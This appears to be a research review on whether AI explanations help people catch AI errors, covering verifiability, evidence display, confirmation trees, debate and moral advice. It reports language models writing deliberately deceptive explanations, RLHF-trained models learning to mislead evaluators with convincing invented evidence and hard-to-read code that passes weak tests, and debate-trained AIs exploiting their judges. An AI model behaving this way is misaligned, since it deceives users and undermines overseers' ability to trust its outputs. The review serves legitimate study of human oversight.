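A simplified rule can illustrate the effort account, though Vasconcelos and colleagues do not propose it themselves. Let q be the chance that the AI is wrong, c the chance that checking will reveal the error, b the gain from catching it, and k the effort of checking. A person then checks when

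q × c × b > k.

Suppose the AI is wrong in 20% of cases, catching an error is worth 1 point, and checking a case takes effort equivalent to 0.1 points. If a check reveals 90% of errors, its expected value is 0.2 × 0.9 × 1 = 0.18 points, so it is worth the effort. If it reveals only 20%, its expected value is 0.04 points, so the person accepts the recommendation without checking.

In the maze studies, the highlighted route made the AI's answer easier to check, and the larger bonus increased the reward for catching an error. If people check only when the expected benefit outweighs the effort, they should also check less as AIs improve. When the AI is wrong 5% of the time, a check that reveals 90% of errors will find one only 4.5% of the time.

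The cue account also fits this rule, because people act on their own estimate of q, the AI's error rate. If well-written reasons convince someone that the AI is wrong in 10% of cases instead of 20%, the value she expects from the better check falls from 0.18 to 0.09, and she stops checking. Both accounts could therefore be true, and the same explanation could make checking easier while making it seem less necessary.

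### Explanations that make an answer checkable

Fok and Weld argue that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they let people verify the recommendation. Verifiability here means how far an explanation lets a person check the recommendation with less effort than solving the problem unaided. In one of their examples, someone asks an AI where Albert Einstein was born. The AI answers "Ulm" and highlights a sentence in a trusted source that gives Ulm as his birthplace. The person can confirm the answer from that sentence without reading the rest of the article.

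Highlighting works less well for judging whether a film review is positive. In another of their examples, the reviewer praises the special effects and the theme, then complains about the characters and calls the film terrible. The AI wrongly classifies the review as positive. If it highlights the praise, the reader sees real evidence for the wrong answer. To find the mistake, she has to read the whole review, as she would have without the AI.

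Fok and Weld compare verifiable explanations to a class of mathematical problems whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check. For example, it can take a very long time to work out whether a map can be coloured with three colours so that no neighbouring countries match. Once someone has coloured the map, anyone can check it by looking at each border.

Verifiable explanations can make even a poor AI useful. In a hypothetical case from Fok and Weld, an AI classifies only 10% of images correctly, but its explanations always reveal whether it is right. Avery, who classifies 80% correctly alone, accepts the AI's answer when it is right and otherwise works unaided. Avery's accuracy is then

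0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.82.

Without a way to check, following this AI more often would usually make Avery less accurate.

A small change in the question can make an explanation much less useful. If the task is to find the nearest of three exits from a maze, rather than any exit, Fok and Weld predict that a route to one exit would not help much, since another might be nearer, but that the shortest routes to all three would. They also argue that verifiability matters more than faithfulness for a single decision, since even an unfaithful explanation may let a reader check the answer.

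To support their thesis, Fok and Weld list 29 results from earlier studies. In the five cases where they judged that the explanations allowed verification, people and the AI together did better than either alone. This happened in only three of the other 24 cases, and in those three, people who saw only the AI's recommendations and confidence scores also did better with the AI than either did alone. Fok and Weld classified the explanations after the results were public, so this pattern is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be.

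Some results fit the thesis less well. Chen and colleagues found that similar cases helped people override the AI by showing where it had failed before, even though the cases could not prove an answer right. Cohen and colleagues later found that rationales helped on LSAT questions, although Fok and Weld had judged that an earlier set of rationales for that task did not let people verify answers. Whether people can check an answer may therefore depend on how well the explanation is written, as well as on the task.

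For some decisions, no explanation could let a person verify the AI's answer. Nobody can prove today that a borrower will repay a loan, because repayment depends partly on future events. Fok and Weld place lending decisions among what the psychologists Laughlin and Adamopoulos (1980) call judgmental tasks, which involve evaluation or taste and have no demonstrably correct answer. Groups succeed at such tasks by reaching agreement, whereas on a math problem one member with the right answer can demonstrate it to the others.

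Predictions about loans still differ from questions of taste because a researcher can eventually check whether the borrower repaid or defaulted, while no later event will settle which of two paintings is more beautiful.

### Two kinds of difficulty

An experiment at LMU Munich seems to contradict the maze studies. *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer* (Zhang, Buchner and colleagues, 2024) found that explanations reduced overreliance on the AI when decisions were easy but not when they were hard. In the experiment, 200 people read short biographies and chose each person's profession from five options. Everyone saw the prediction of an AI that was right about 74% of the time, and 97 of them also saw highlights on the words that counted most for and against that prediction.

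The researchers measured difficulty by how much people disagreed about a biography when they had no AI. If a is the share who chose the most popular answer, the score is

difficulty = 1 − (a − 0.2) / 0.8.

The disagreement score is 0 when everyone agrees and 1 when the answers are spread evenly over the five professions. Among the 14 biographies that the AI got wrong, the score ranged from 0.10, where 92% of people agreed, to 0.66, where about 47% did.

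On the easiest biographies, people who saw the highlights agreed with the AI's wrong predictions less often than people who saw only the predictions. This benefit shrank as the biographies got harder and appeared to reverse on the hardest ones. The change with difficulty was statistically significant for agreement with the AI (p = 0.039) but not for accuracy (p = 0.118), and both results come from one task with 14 biographies. Even on easy biographies, people who saw a wrong prediction, with or without highlights, gave that wrong answer more often than people working alone.

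Zhang and colleagues explain that a large maze and a difficult biography are hard in different ways. A large maze takes more effort than a small one, but it has one clear solution, and a highlighted route saves most of the effort. A difficult biography takes no longer to read than an easy one, but the person could plausibly have any of several professions. Highlighting the words that influenced the AI doesn't help much, because a reader who can't tell whether the person is a teacher or a professor also can't tell whether the AI gave the word "students" too much weight.

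In the checking rule, the highlighted route reduces k, the effort of checking a large maze. With a difficult biography, c is low, so people can study the highlights carefully and still miss the error. Zhang and colleagues think many real decisions resemble the biographies. For example, one medical scan may be no more complex than another but have a much less certain diagnosis.

### Learning from outcome feedback

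When people can't check an individual answer, they may still learn from experience which recommendations to doubt. To do so, they need outcome feedback, which tells them the right answer after each decision. Berger and colleagues compared studies with and without feedback among the 74 that Vaccaro and colleagues had pooled. They measured human-AI synergy, which is positive when a person and an AI do better together than the better of the two does alone.

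Berger and colleagues conclude that explanations increase synergy only when feedback lets people learn how reliable the AI is. Among people who had explanations, synergy averaged 0.30 (95% interval −0.18 to 0.48) with feedback and −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) without it. The estimated difference was 0.60 (0 to 0.94). Among people who had no explanations, they found no sign that feedback made a difference.

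These are comparisons between studies, which may also have differed in their tasks, participants or AIs. None of the 74 studies randomly assigned participants to receive feedback or not. Bansal and colleagues, for instance, gave feedback after every question but also used an AI about as accurate as the participants, and either choice could help people and an AI do well together. The results kept the same direction when Berger and colleagues adjusted for other recorded differences between the studies. But only ten studies included feedback, and 24 of the 370 results came from people who had both feedback and explanations. The interval for those people also includes zero.

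Explanations can fail to help even when people get feedback on their decisions. In experiments by Alufaisan and colleagues, participants received feedback after every decision, but the rules explaining the AI's predictions still had no detectable benefit. Outside the laboratory, feedback is often late or missing. For example, a bank that refuses a loan never finds out whether the applicant would have repaid it.

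Explanations may also teach people about their own weaknesses, even without feedback. In *Knowing (Not) to Know*, von Zahn and colleagues asked 149 German estate agents to predict the listing prices of flats, and 200 finance and insurance professionals to predict whether borrowers would repay their loans. Participants could make each prediction themselves or hand it to an AI, whose answer they would see only at the end. Before starting, some studied charts and examples showing how the AI generally used each kind of information.

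These explanations led people to delegate more often and more effectively, mainly by reducing their overconfidence where the AI's logic differed from theirs. For example, a loan officer might notice that the AI relies heavily on whether an applicant is a new client, start to doubt her own judgment of new clients, and hand those cases over. Participants delegated without seeing the AI's answers, so the experiments didn't test whether explanations help people catch its mistakes.

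### Making people think first

Cognitive forcing makes people think before they see or accept an AI's advice. A system might ask users for their own answer first, make them wait for the advice, or show it only on request. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested such measures in *To Trust or to Think*. According to Vasconcelos and colleagues, the measures made people follow fewer wrong recommendations but also fewer right ones. Kornowicz (2024) reports in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* that they did not improve overall performance compared with ordinary explanations.

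The d(2p − 1) rule gives the accuracy lost to this kind of underreliance. Suppose a task has two options and the AI is right 75% of the time. If forcing makes people follow both right and wrong recommendations ten points less often, their accuracy falls by five points. That loss may be acceptable only where wrong recommendations are especially harmful.

People also tend to dislike being slowed down. Vasconcelos and colleagues report that participants in *To Trust or to Think* did best in the conditions they liked and trusted least. An employer that chose the system its staff preferred could therefore end up with the least effective one.

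### Showing people the evidence

A system can make the evidence for its recommendation easier to inspect instead of forcing people to think. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 people to assess eight claims with help from a language model that judged half of them correctly. One claim was that a windmill could spin until it fell apart without generating as much energy as it took to build. Participants could open the two documents behind the AI's verdict without leaving the page. They then chose whether to use the verdict or do more research.

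All participants saw the verdict and the AI's certainty as a percentage. One group also read a prose explanation of the verdict, and another read an explanation of why the AI was more or less certain.

| | Right verdicts used | Wrong verdicts used | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict and certainty only | 72.8% | 35.5% | 37 points |
| With explanation of verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% | 37 points |
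| With explanation of certainty | 71.4% | 32.1% | 39 points |

(The discrimination scores follow from the other two columns.)

The differences between the groups were not statistically significant. Warren and colleagues suggest that access to the evidence made up for differences between the explanations, and that explanations do not necessarily cause overreliance when people can look at it. But every group had that access, so the experiment does not show how much the evidence helped.

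Prose explanations seemed to reduce how much people read. Without an explanation, 83% of participants opened both documents for every claim, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups that had one. Only three of the 208 participants never opened a document, whereas most people in Kim and colleagues' study never opened a source. One likely reason is that Warren and colleagues put the documents beside the claim, where reading them took less effort than following a link.

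People who check the evidence spend more time and may reject good advice. Participants chose to do more research on about 27% of the claims that the AI had judged correctly. They faced no penalty for this in the experiment, but it would take up a professional fact-checker's time. In early trials, where people had no time limit and only had to say whether a claim was true, they often read the documents and ignored the AI. The researchers then changed the task so that participants would consider the AI's advice.

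People can read the evidence and still judge it badly. Warren and colleagues removed the names of the sources to prevent bias, and some participants tried to guess a document's reliability from its style. Some found documents with statistics more credible, although they could not know where the numbers came from.

### Giving evidence without a recommendation

*Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (Miller, 2023) proposes a more radical change, called "evaluative AI". The system offers evidence for and against each likely option instead of recommending an answer, and people decide which evidence to look at. A doctor might see that two diseases are plausible and then ask for the evidence for and against each. With no recommendation to accept, she has to weigh the evidence herself.

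Kornowicz tested this idea with 375 people in Germany. Each participant read 20 facts about each of four people, such as their age and whether they had a degree, and estimated the probability that each person earned more than the median income. One group worked without AI. Other groups saw the AI's estimate, its evidence for and against, or both. The evaluative AI group could open the evidence with two buttons but never saw an estimate.

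Kornowicz scored the estimates with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. Lower scores are better. An estimate of 80% that a person earns more than the median scores 0.04 if the person does and 0.64 if not. Always answering 50% gives a score of 0.25.

| | Brier score | Seconds per decision |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.200 | 41 |
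| Recommendation only | 0.173 | 41 |
| Evidence only | 0.185 | 56 |
| Recommendation and evidence | 0.201 | 57 |
| Evaluative AI | 0.230 | 52 |

People using evaluative AI had the worst average score, but scores did not differ significantly between the groups (p = 0.154). Each person made only four decisions, so individual scores were noisy and the study could have missed a modest benefit or harm. The difference in time was clearer, with people using evaluative AI taking about ten seconds, or about a quarter, longer per decision than those who saw only a recommendation.

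The evidence may not have been worth that time, because it consisted of facts participants had already read, sorted by whether they raised or lowered the AI's estimate. Someone who didn't know how strongly a degree predicts income could see that a degree raised the AI's estimate, but couldn't check whether it should have. In the evaluative AI group, only 57 of 91 people opened both sets of evidence every time. Kornowicz suggests that the others may have decided looking wasn't worth their time, as the effort account would predict, or may have distrusted the AI.

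A similar experiment by Le and colleagues (2024) had a better result. According to Kornowicz, participants in that experiment classified house prices more accurately with evidence for several options than with recommendations, and took no longer. The system showed some of the evidence from the start, so people did not have to ask for it, and each house had six features instead of 20. Miller designed the approach for experts making important decisions, and neither experiment tested it with them.

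### Keeping human and AI judgments separate

The remedies so far all depend on people to decide how much weight to give an AI. A hybrid confirmation tree instead combines human and AI judgments with a fixed rule. One person and the AI each judge the case without seeing the other's answer. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person who hasn't seen either answer breaks the tie.

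The result is the same as a majority vote among two people and an AI, except that the second person votes only when needed. If h is the accuracy of each person, p is the accuracy of the AI, and their errors are independent, the accuracy of the tree is

h·p + h²(1 − p) + (1 − h)·p·h.

The first term covers cases where the first person and the AI are both right. The other two cover cases where they disagree and the second person sides with whichever is right. If people are right 70% of the time and the AI 77%, total accuracy is about 81%, better than either alone. If people are right only 51% of the time, little better than chance, total accuracy falls to about 64%, well below the AI's own.

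In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) tested the tree method on ten existing datasets, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting fake videos. They combined the AI's judgments with those that unaided people had already made. The method was more accurate than people who received the AI's advice in every dataset, and by 4.5 percentage points overall.

Four of the datasets included people who also saw explanations, in 16 conditions. The tree was more accurate in 11 of these, about equal in two and worse in three. The three where it was worse all used Lai and Tan's hotel reviews, which unaided people classified correctly only 51.1% of the time. Among expert dermatologists, explanations did not improve on plain AI advice, but the tree raised accuracy by three points.

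The tree achieves this by making better use of the AI's right answers, although it catches fewer of the AI's mistakes. When the AI was right, the tree was correct 10.4 percentage points more often than people who received advice, but when the AI was wrong, the tree was correct 11.9 points less often. It was still more accurate overall because the AI was right in 77% of cases. If those two gaps stayed the same, the advantage would disappear with an AI that was right about 53% of the time.

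The disagreements between the first person and the AI show why. When the AI was right, the second person sided with it 71% of the time, while people who received its advice gave up their own answer 34% of the time. When the AI was wrong, the figures were 53% and 20%. Discrimination, the gap between the rates when the AI was right and when it was wrong, was therefore 18 points for the second person and 14 for people with advice. The second person differed mainly in siding with the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong, partly because independent people often made the same mistakes as the AI.

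The method also requires more labour. Depending on the dataset, 22% to 49% of cases needed a second person, while the advice that Berger and colleagues compared it with was given to only one person per case. The method best suits work where the total number of correct decisions matters most and people are fairly good at the task. If people review cases mainly to catch the AI's mistakes, the tree would do worse than simply giving them the advice.

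## Do opposing arguments protect people from a persuasive wrong explanation?

People are less likely to notice a mistake if someone wrote the explanation to deceive them, or if developers selected it because users tend to accept it. One proposed safeguard is to have a second AI argue the other side.

### Explanations written to deceive

In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (2025), Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues asked 589 Americans to rate 20 news headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). After each rating, participants saw an AI's verdict and could revise their answer. About half of the verdicts were deliberately wrong. One group saw only the verdict, and the other also saw an explanation written by GPT-3, an early language model. In one false headline, Planned Parenthood, an American abortion provider, had announced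 an "Abort-a-Palooza". In its deceptive explanation, GPT-3 called the headline true and described a nationwide bus tour to publicise an abortion campaign.

A wrong verdict without a reason raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points, and adding a deceptive reason raised it by another 0.32 points. Wrong verdicts with deceptive reasons also reduced belief in true headlines more than wrong verdicts alone did.

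Deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did, but this doesn't show that lies are inherently more convincing. The researchers measured how far each rating moved, and someone who already leans towards the truth has less room to move when the AI confirms it. The researchers also hadn't planned this comparison in advance.

Faulty logic made deceptive explanations of false headlines less convincing. An explanation is logically invalid if it could be true while the conclusion is false. For example, owning a boat does not show that a senator took a bribe. In *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing* (2024), an earlier version of the article, Danry and colleagues report that people believed false headlines 0.35 points less when the deceptive explanation was invalid (p = 0.02). Validity made no significant difference for true headlines, which the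 AI wrongly called false.

A careful reader can notice a gap in an argument without outside knowledge, but has to know or look up the facts to notice a false premise. People who did better on a test of reflective thinking were not significantly better at resisting deceptive explanations. People who said they knew more about a headline's topic were slightly more likely to believe a false headline after reading a deceptive explanation.

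### When approval becomes the target

An AI can learn to mislead people even if nobody intends it to. Many developers train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and the developers adjust the first model to produce answers with higher predicted ratings. If raters sometimes approve wrong answers that sound right, the training also rewards the model for sounding right.

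*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) compared language models' answers before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In one task, 35 people experienced in reading and question-answering had three minutes to decide whether a model's answer to a question about a long passage was correct. They could consult the passage and read the model's argument for its answer. In the other task, ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and could run it on their own test cases. Both groups earned more for correct judgments.

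The researchers trained the reading model either on ratings of similar answers and arguments or on general preferences from a public website where users compare chatbots. Approval rose in every case, but the model's answers became barely more accurate.

| | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task ratings | 6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
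| Reading, general preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

(The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.)

In programming, approval and errors both rose by about 14 points. Approving more working programs would have reduced errors, so nearly all of the additional approvals must have been of programs that did not work.

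Before training, the reading model's arguments for wrong answers often contained contradictions. After training, the arguments were more consistent and the invented evidence in them was more convincing. Contradictions were one of the few signs that helped people reject a wrong answer in Kim and colleagues' experiment, so this kind of training can remove those signs. The programming model learned to write code that was harder to read but still passed the simple tests that evaluators tended to write.

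The evaluators spent at least as much time on the outputs of the trained models, so they had not become careless. When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded a model for being correct, its answers improved and its mistakes misled people far less often, so the training method alone was not to blame. However, the models were small, the time limits were short, and the reward in the programming task came from two simple tests in place of human ratings.

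Wen and colleagues call this a consequence of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes less reliable once people optimise for it. Here the measure is how often people accept a recommendation, and the aim is good judgment. Both may rise at first, because people tend to accept good reasons. But bad reasons can also increase acceptance, and a developer who counts only acceptance cannot tell whether good or bad reasons increased it.

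Suppose a company tests two styles of explanation with an AI that is right 70% of the time. With the first style, users follow 80% of right recommendations and 40% of wrong ones. With the second, they follow 90% and 80%. The company picks the second because overall acceptance is higher, at 87% instead of 68%. Without anyone necessarily intending it, users then make correct decisions 69% of the time instead of 74%, and their discrimination, the gap between how often they follow right and wrong recommendations, is 10 points instead of 40. Asking users which style they prefer may not prevent this, since the doctors in Kayser and colleagues' study liked text explanations best even though these misled them.

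### How well AI can argue

Selecting for persuasion matters more as AIs become better persuaders. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* reports experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people. Participants rated their agreement with a policy position out of 100, discussed it by text message with a person or an AI who argued for it, and then rated their agreement again. Compared with a chat about something unrelated, ordinary people raised participants' agreement by 4.7 points and elite debaters raised it by 8.3. The AI raised it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Of the participants who had opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human persuader, depending on the group of persuaders.

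In a separate experiment, the AI was also more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations to Save the Children. Policy positions and donation decisions have no correct answer, but a skilled persuader could also be told to argue for a false claim.

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports that language models defended false answers as persuasively as true ones when people had little confidence in their own answer. True answers had an advantage only when people were already confident in them. People rarely have such confidence when they most need advice. Participants gave only 21% of their initial answers with at least 90% confidence, and 45% of those were wrong.

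### How debate works

In 2018, Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate as a way for people to supervise AIs that know more than they do. Two equally capable AIs defend different answers to a question, and a person who knows less than either of them decides which is right. The researchers hoped that exposing a lie would be easier than defending one.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used the following procedure:

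1. The researchers choose a question about a short story, with one right answer and one plausible wrong answer. The two AIs can read the story, but the judge can't.
2. They assign one answer to each AI. The judge does not know which is right.
3. Both AIs write an opening argument at the same time. Software checks their quotations from the story and marks those that are genuine.
4. In two more rounds, each AI reads the previous arguments and responds to them.
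5. The judge reads the whole exchange and chooses an answer. In one version, the judge can also ask questions between rounds.

Suppose two AIs argue about why a captain in a story turned his ship around, and the judge has never read the story. One AI says he was afraid and quotes a line in which his hands shake. The other quotes the next line, which says he had a fever. The judge can now see that the first quotation was misleading. With only the first AI, she would have had to guess that something was missing and ask for it.

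Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which one AI, the consultant, argues for a single answer and a judge can question it. They assign the consultant the wrong answer half the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in much the same position as a consultancy judge. An ordinary recommendation with a rationale also presents one side, although a real AI usually argues for the answer it considers right.

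### The first experiments with human judges

Early experiments found no benefit from showing people opposing arguments. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues had people familiar with a text write one argument for the right answer and one for a wrong answer. The arguments did not help judges who hadn't read the full text. Their follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), added a round of counter-arguments and found that people still did about as well with the arguments as without them.

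Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) had more success with human debaters in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. Judges chose the right answer 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after a consultancy (p = 0.04). Dishonest human consultants deceived their judges 40% of the time. When AIs argued instead, accuracy was 78% with debate and 80% with consultancy. One reason was that the AIs of 2023 were bad at defending wrong answers, so judges had less need of an opponent to expose the flaws.

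In early 2024, Khan and colleagues reported a clear benefit from debate with stronger AIs. Human judges were right 60% of the time with only the question and the two answers, 78% with consultancy and 88% with debate. Consultancy and debate had the same total word limit, so more text doesn't explain the higher accuracy with debate. Letting judges ask questions during a debate didn't change their accuracy.

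In consultancy, judges most often made mistakes because they failed to get an important quotation out of a consultant who was defending the wrong answer. In debate, the most common problem was that the AI defending the right answer argued badly, usually by choosing poor quotations. Debate therefore gives judges little protection from a wrong explanation when the AI arguing against it is weak.

Khan and colleagues also tested the effect of selecting arguments for persuasiveness, this time with a language model as the judge. They generated several arguments and kept the one that another model rated most persuasive. More persuasive consultants made the judge less accurate, as Goodhart's law would suggest, but more persuasive debaters made it more accurate. Competition seems to have changed the effect of the selection, which improved arguments for the right answer more than arguments for the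 wrong one. This is encouraging, but it does not show that the same would happen with human judges or after extensive training. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) cites recent work in which AIs trained through debate also learned to exploit weaknesses in the AI that judged them.

### Contested and unfamiliar claims

People already have opinions on many questions, unlike judges who know nothing about an obscure short story. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) therefore tested debate on claims about COVID-19, such as whether homemade cloth masks block the virus less well than surgical ones. They recruited 68 judges, half with mainstream views on the disease and half with sceptical views. Each judge answered, took part in three rounds of debate or consultancy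 with GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and then answered again. The AIs could cite reference sources.

Debate raised judges' accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while accuracy fell slightly after consultancy, from 61.4% to 60.0%. Debate's advantage over consultancy was 15.2 points among judges with mainstream views. Among sceptical judges it was 4.7 points, which could be due to chance (p = 0.2).

The average for consultancy hides two large and opposite effects, which appear when the sessions are grouped by whether the consultant was right.

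| | Sessions | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 448 | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Consultant defends the right answer | 218 | 61.9% | 83.9% |
| Consultant defends the wrong answer | 230 | 60.9% | 37.4% |

(The consultancy figures combine results that Rahman and colleagues give separately for consultants who agreed and disagreed with the judge.)

Consultants raised judges' accuracy by 22 points when they argued for the right answer and lowered it by about 23 when they argued for the wrong one. These similar shifts are what one would expect if judges could not tell a sound argument from an unsound one. Judges accepted 83.9% of the right answers that consultants defended and 62.6% of the wrong ones, a gap of 21 points. After a debate, they accepted 70.1% of the right answers and 29.9% of the wrong ones, a gap of 40 points.

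In this experiment, adding an opponent roughly halved the share of wrong answers that judges accepted. It also made judges less likely to accept right answers, since a debater opposed those too. Judges were overconfident after debates, but less so than after consultancies. Their Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.231 with debate and 0.335 with consultancy. The consultancy score is worse than they would have got by always answering 50%.

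Carro and colleagues used more recent AIs and topics that most people know little about, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of natural molecules). Judges chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028). In a separate group with a consultant, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be due to chance.

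The gain from debate looks large partly because that group started below 50%, the accuracy expected from guessing. It finished only modestly above 50%. The percentages imply about 92 judges in the debate group and 80 in the consultancy group. With groups of that size, a simple calculation suggests the gap between their final scores could be due to chance (p ≈ 0.24). Two other groups read debates and then discussed the answer with others. Their accuracy rose by 11 and 4 points before the discussion, but neither gain was significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests. All three debate groups improved, but the size of the benefit is uncertain.

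Combining several judges' answers after a debate gave better results. When Carro and colleagues took a majority vote, group accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. Letting people discuss the debate did not improve the results further.

### Is consultancy a fair comparison?

Assigning the consultant a wrong answer half the time makes consultancy look worse than advice from a good AI. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) avoids this problem by letting the AI give its own answer and comparing the results with and without a critic.

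The figures from Rahman and colleagues show how much this matters. If p is the consultant's accuracy and judges accept right and wrong answers at the same rates as before, their accuracy is

0.839p + 0.374(1 − p).

If the consultant is right half the time (p = 0.5), judges would be right about 61% of the time. Their accuracy would match debate's 70.1% if the consultant were right about 70% of the time, and would reach 79% if it were right 90% of the time. These are rough estimates, because judges might follow an honest AI at different rates than one defending an assigned answer.

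As with hybrid confirmation trees, whether to use debate depends on the purpose. Debate is better suited to cases where the AI may be unreliable or where accepting a wrong recommendation does much more harm than rejecting a right one.

### Critics and false alarms

A second AI can also point out flaws in a recommendation without defending an alternative. It might note that a program fails when a list is empty, or that a quotation leaves out half the sentence. People can often check a specific objection like this more easily than they can find the flaw themselves. Wen and colleagues list critiques among the main ways of helping human evaluators, and cite Saunders and colleagues (2022) for testing them on subtle, misleading errors. They say most research on such aids has not used errors of that kind.

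Critics also raise false alarms, and an unfounded objection can itself be a persuasive wrong explanation. When the AI in the headline experiment called a true headline false, giving a reason further reduced people's belief in it. Some consultants in the COVID-19 consultancies argued against the judge's first answer, which gives a rough measure of the danger. When the consultant was right to disagree, 74.7% of judges switched to the right answer, but 50.7% gave up a right answer when the consultant was wrong.

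Even a critic that finds most errors could therefore lower accuracy if the original AI is usually right. Suppose an AI is right in 90 cases out of 100, people normally accept its answers, and a critic objects to eight of the ten wrong answers and 18 of the 90 right ones. If people respond to objections as the judges did, they will correct about six mistakes and abandon about nine right answers, so accuracy will fall from 90% to about 87%. If the critic objected to only five right answers, people would abandon two or three of them and accuracy would rise to about 93%. People would do better still if they could check each objection before acting on it.

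### What debate's successes depended on

The largest success with AI debaters depended on a text hidden from the judge and software that verified quotations from it. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that, without verified quotations, an AI defending the wrong answer could invent a different story. The judge would then have no way to choose between two confident accounts. Khan and colleagues expect debates on other subjects to need some equivalent of the verified quotations, such as experimental data for a question in physics.

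The hidden text also gave the debaters information that the judge lacked. According to Carro and colleagues' summary of earlier research, when debaters and judges have the same information, judges who see a debate do not consistently do better than judges who answer directly. Judges in Carro and colleagues' own study improved without a hidden text, but they were non-experts on unfamiliar topics and still knew much less than the AIs.

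These experiments also gave the judge two answers, one of which was right, so a judge who found a flaw in one could safely choose the other. Outside such experiments, both options may be bad. Someone has to choose the options before a debate begins, and the debate may not reveal a better one. For example, if a company asks two AIs whether to build a factory in Leeds or Hull, both may argue well even though the best choice is not to build.

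The researchers needed an answer key to learn that persuasive debaters made judges more accurate while persuasive consultants made them less accurate. Judges' approval alone could not have shown this. When a disagreement is partly about values, a debate can still bring out considerations one side left out, but the winning argument may only be the one the judge found more persuasive.

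## Do reasons change how people take moral advice from AI?

Suppose a man has promised to sell his old laptop to his uncle for $200, then finds he could get $300 for it online. If he asks a chatbot what to do, researchers have no agreed answer to compare his decision with, so they cannot measure overreliance or discrimination in the usual way.

One substitute is to ask people how good the advice is. In *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026) had 187 people, including a panel of scholars and clergy, rate answers to readers' dilemmas from a *New York Times* column. The raters found GPT-4's advice about as useful as the columnist's. But people's ratings of advice can differ from what they do with it, so most studies measure how far judgments move towards the advice. Researchers randomly assign people to receive advice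 for or against an action, then compare the share of each group that approves of it. The difference between the two shares is the influence of the advice. If reasons matter, this difference should change when the advice comes with an argument.

The gap shows how many verdicts depended on which advice people happened to get, and two opposite recommendations on the same question can't both be right. But a large gap doesn't prove bad judgment, since someone who is torn may sensibly follow an advisor's recommendation.

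### One life for five

Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025), in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, used a dilemma in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pushes a stranger off a bridge into its path, killing him. Before judging whether pushing him was right, participants read a question about sacrificing one person to save five, along with an answer that ChatGPT had written in December 2022. Some answers favored the sacrifice and others opposed it. For about half of the participants, the researchers deleted the argument and left only the recommendation. They also told some participants that the answer came from ChatGPT and others that it came from a moral advisor.

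The experiment ran in May 2023. The researchers analysed responses from the 1,269 people who could later identify both the advisor and the advice. The table gives the share who judged it right to push the stranger.

| Source of the advice | Advised to push | Advised not to push | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, with argument | 70% | 27% | 43 points |
| ChatGPT, without argument | 77% | 23% | 54 points |
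| Moral advisor, with argument | 75% | 18% | 57 points |
| Moral advisor, without argument | 78% | 19% | 59 points |

(The gaps follow from the other two columns.)

The advice had a very large influence in all four rows, and the arguments did not significantly change it. Averaged over the two advisors, the gap was 50 points with an argument and 56.5 without one. A rough calculation from the group sizes suggests that arguments widened the gap by no more than about three points, if at all, so small samples do not explain the lack of a significant change.

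The figures also provide a partial check on whether people discriminated between good and bad advice. Among people who read ChatGPT's arguments, 70% accepted advice to push the stranger and 73% accepted advice not to. Whichever answer is correct, they accepted good and bad advice about equally often. In the other rows, the difference is at most seven points. But this is only one question, and if it has no correct answer, there was no good or bad advice to tell apart.

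*ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* (2023), an earlier experiment by the same three researchers, found that ChatGPT argued for or against the sacrifice depending on how they worded the question. All of the advice included arguments. When it came from ChatGPT, 63% of participants approved of pushing the stranger after advice to push, and 25% after advice not to. These results are close to the later ones, and without the later comparison, readers could naturally have attributed the difference to the arguments.

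Both studies may overstate the influence of advice. The earlier one dropped 59% of its 1,851 participants for failing to identify the advisor or the advice. People who reject a recommendation may later misremember it as agreeing with their own view, and excluding them would inflate the share who followed it. This matters less when comparing advice with and without arguments, because the exclusions applied to both.

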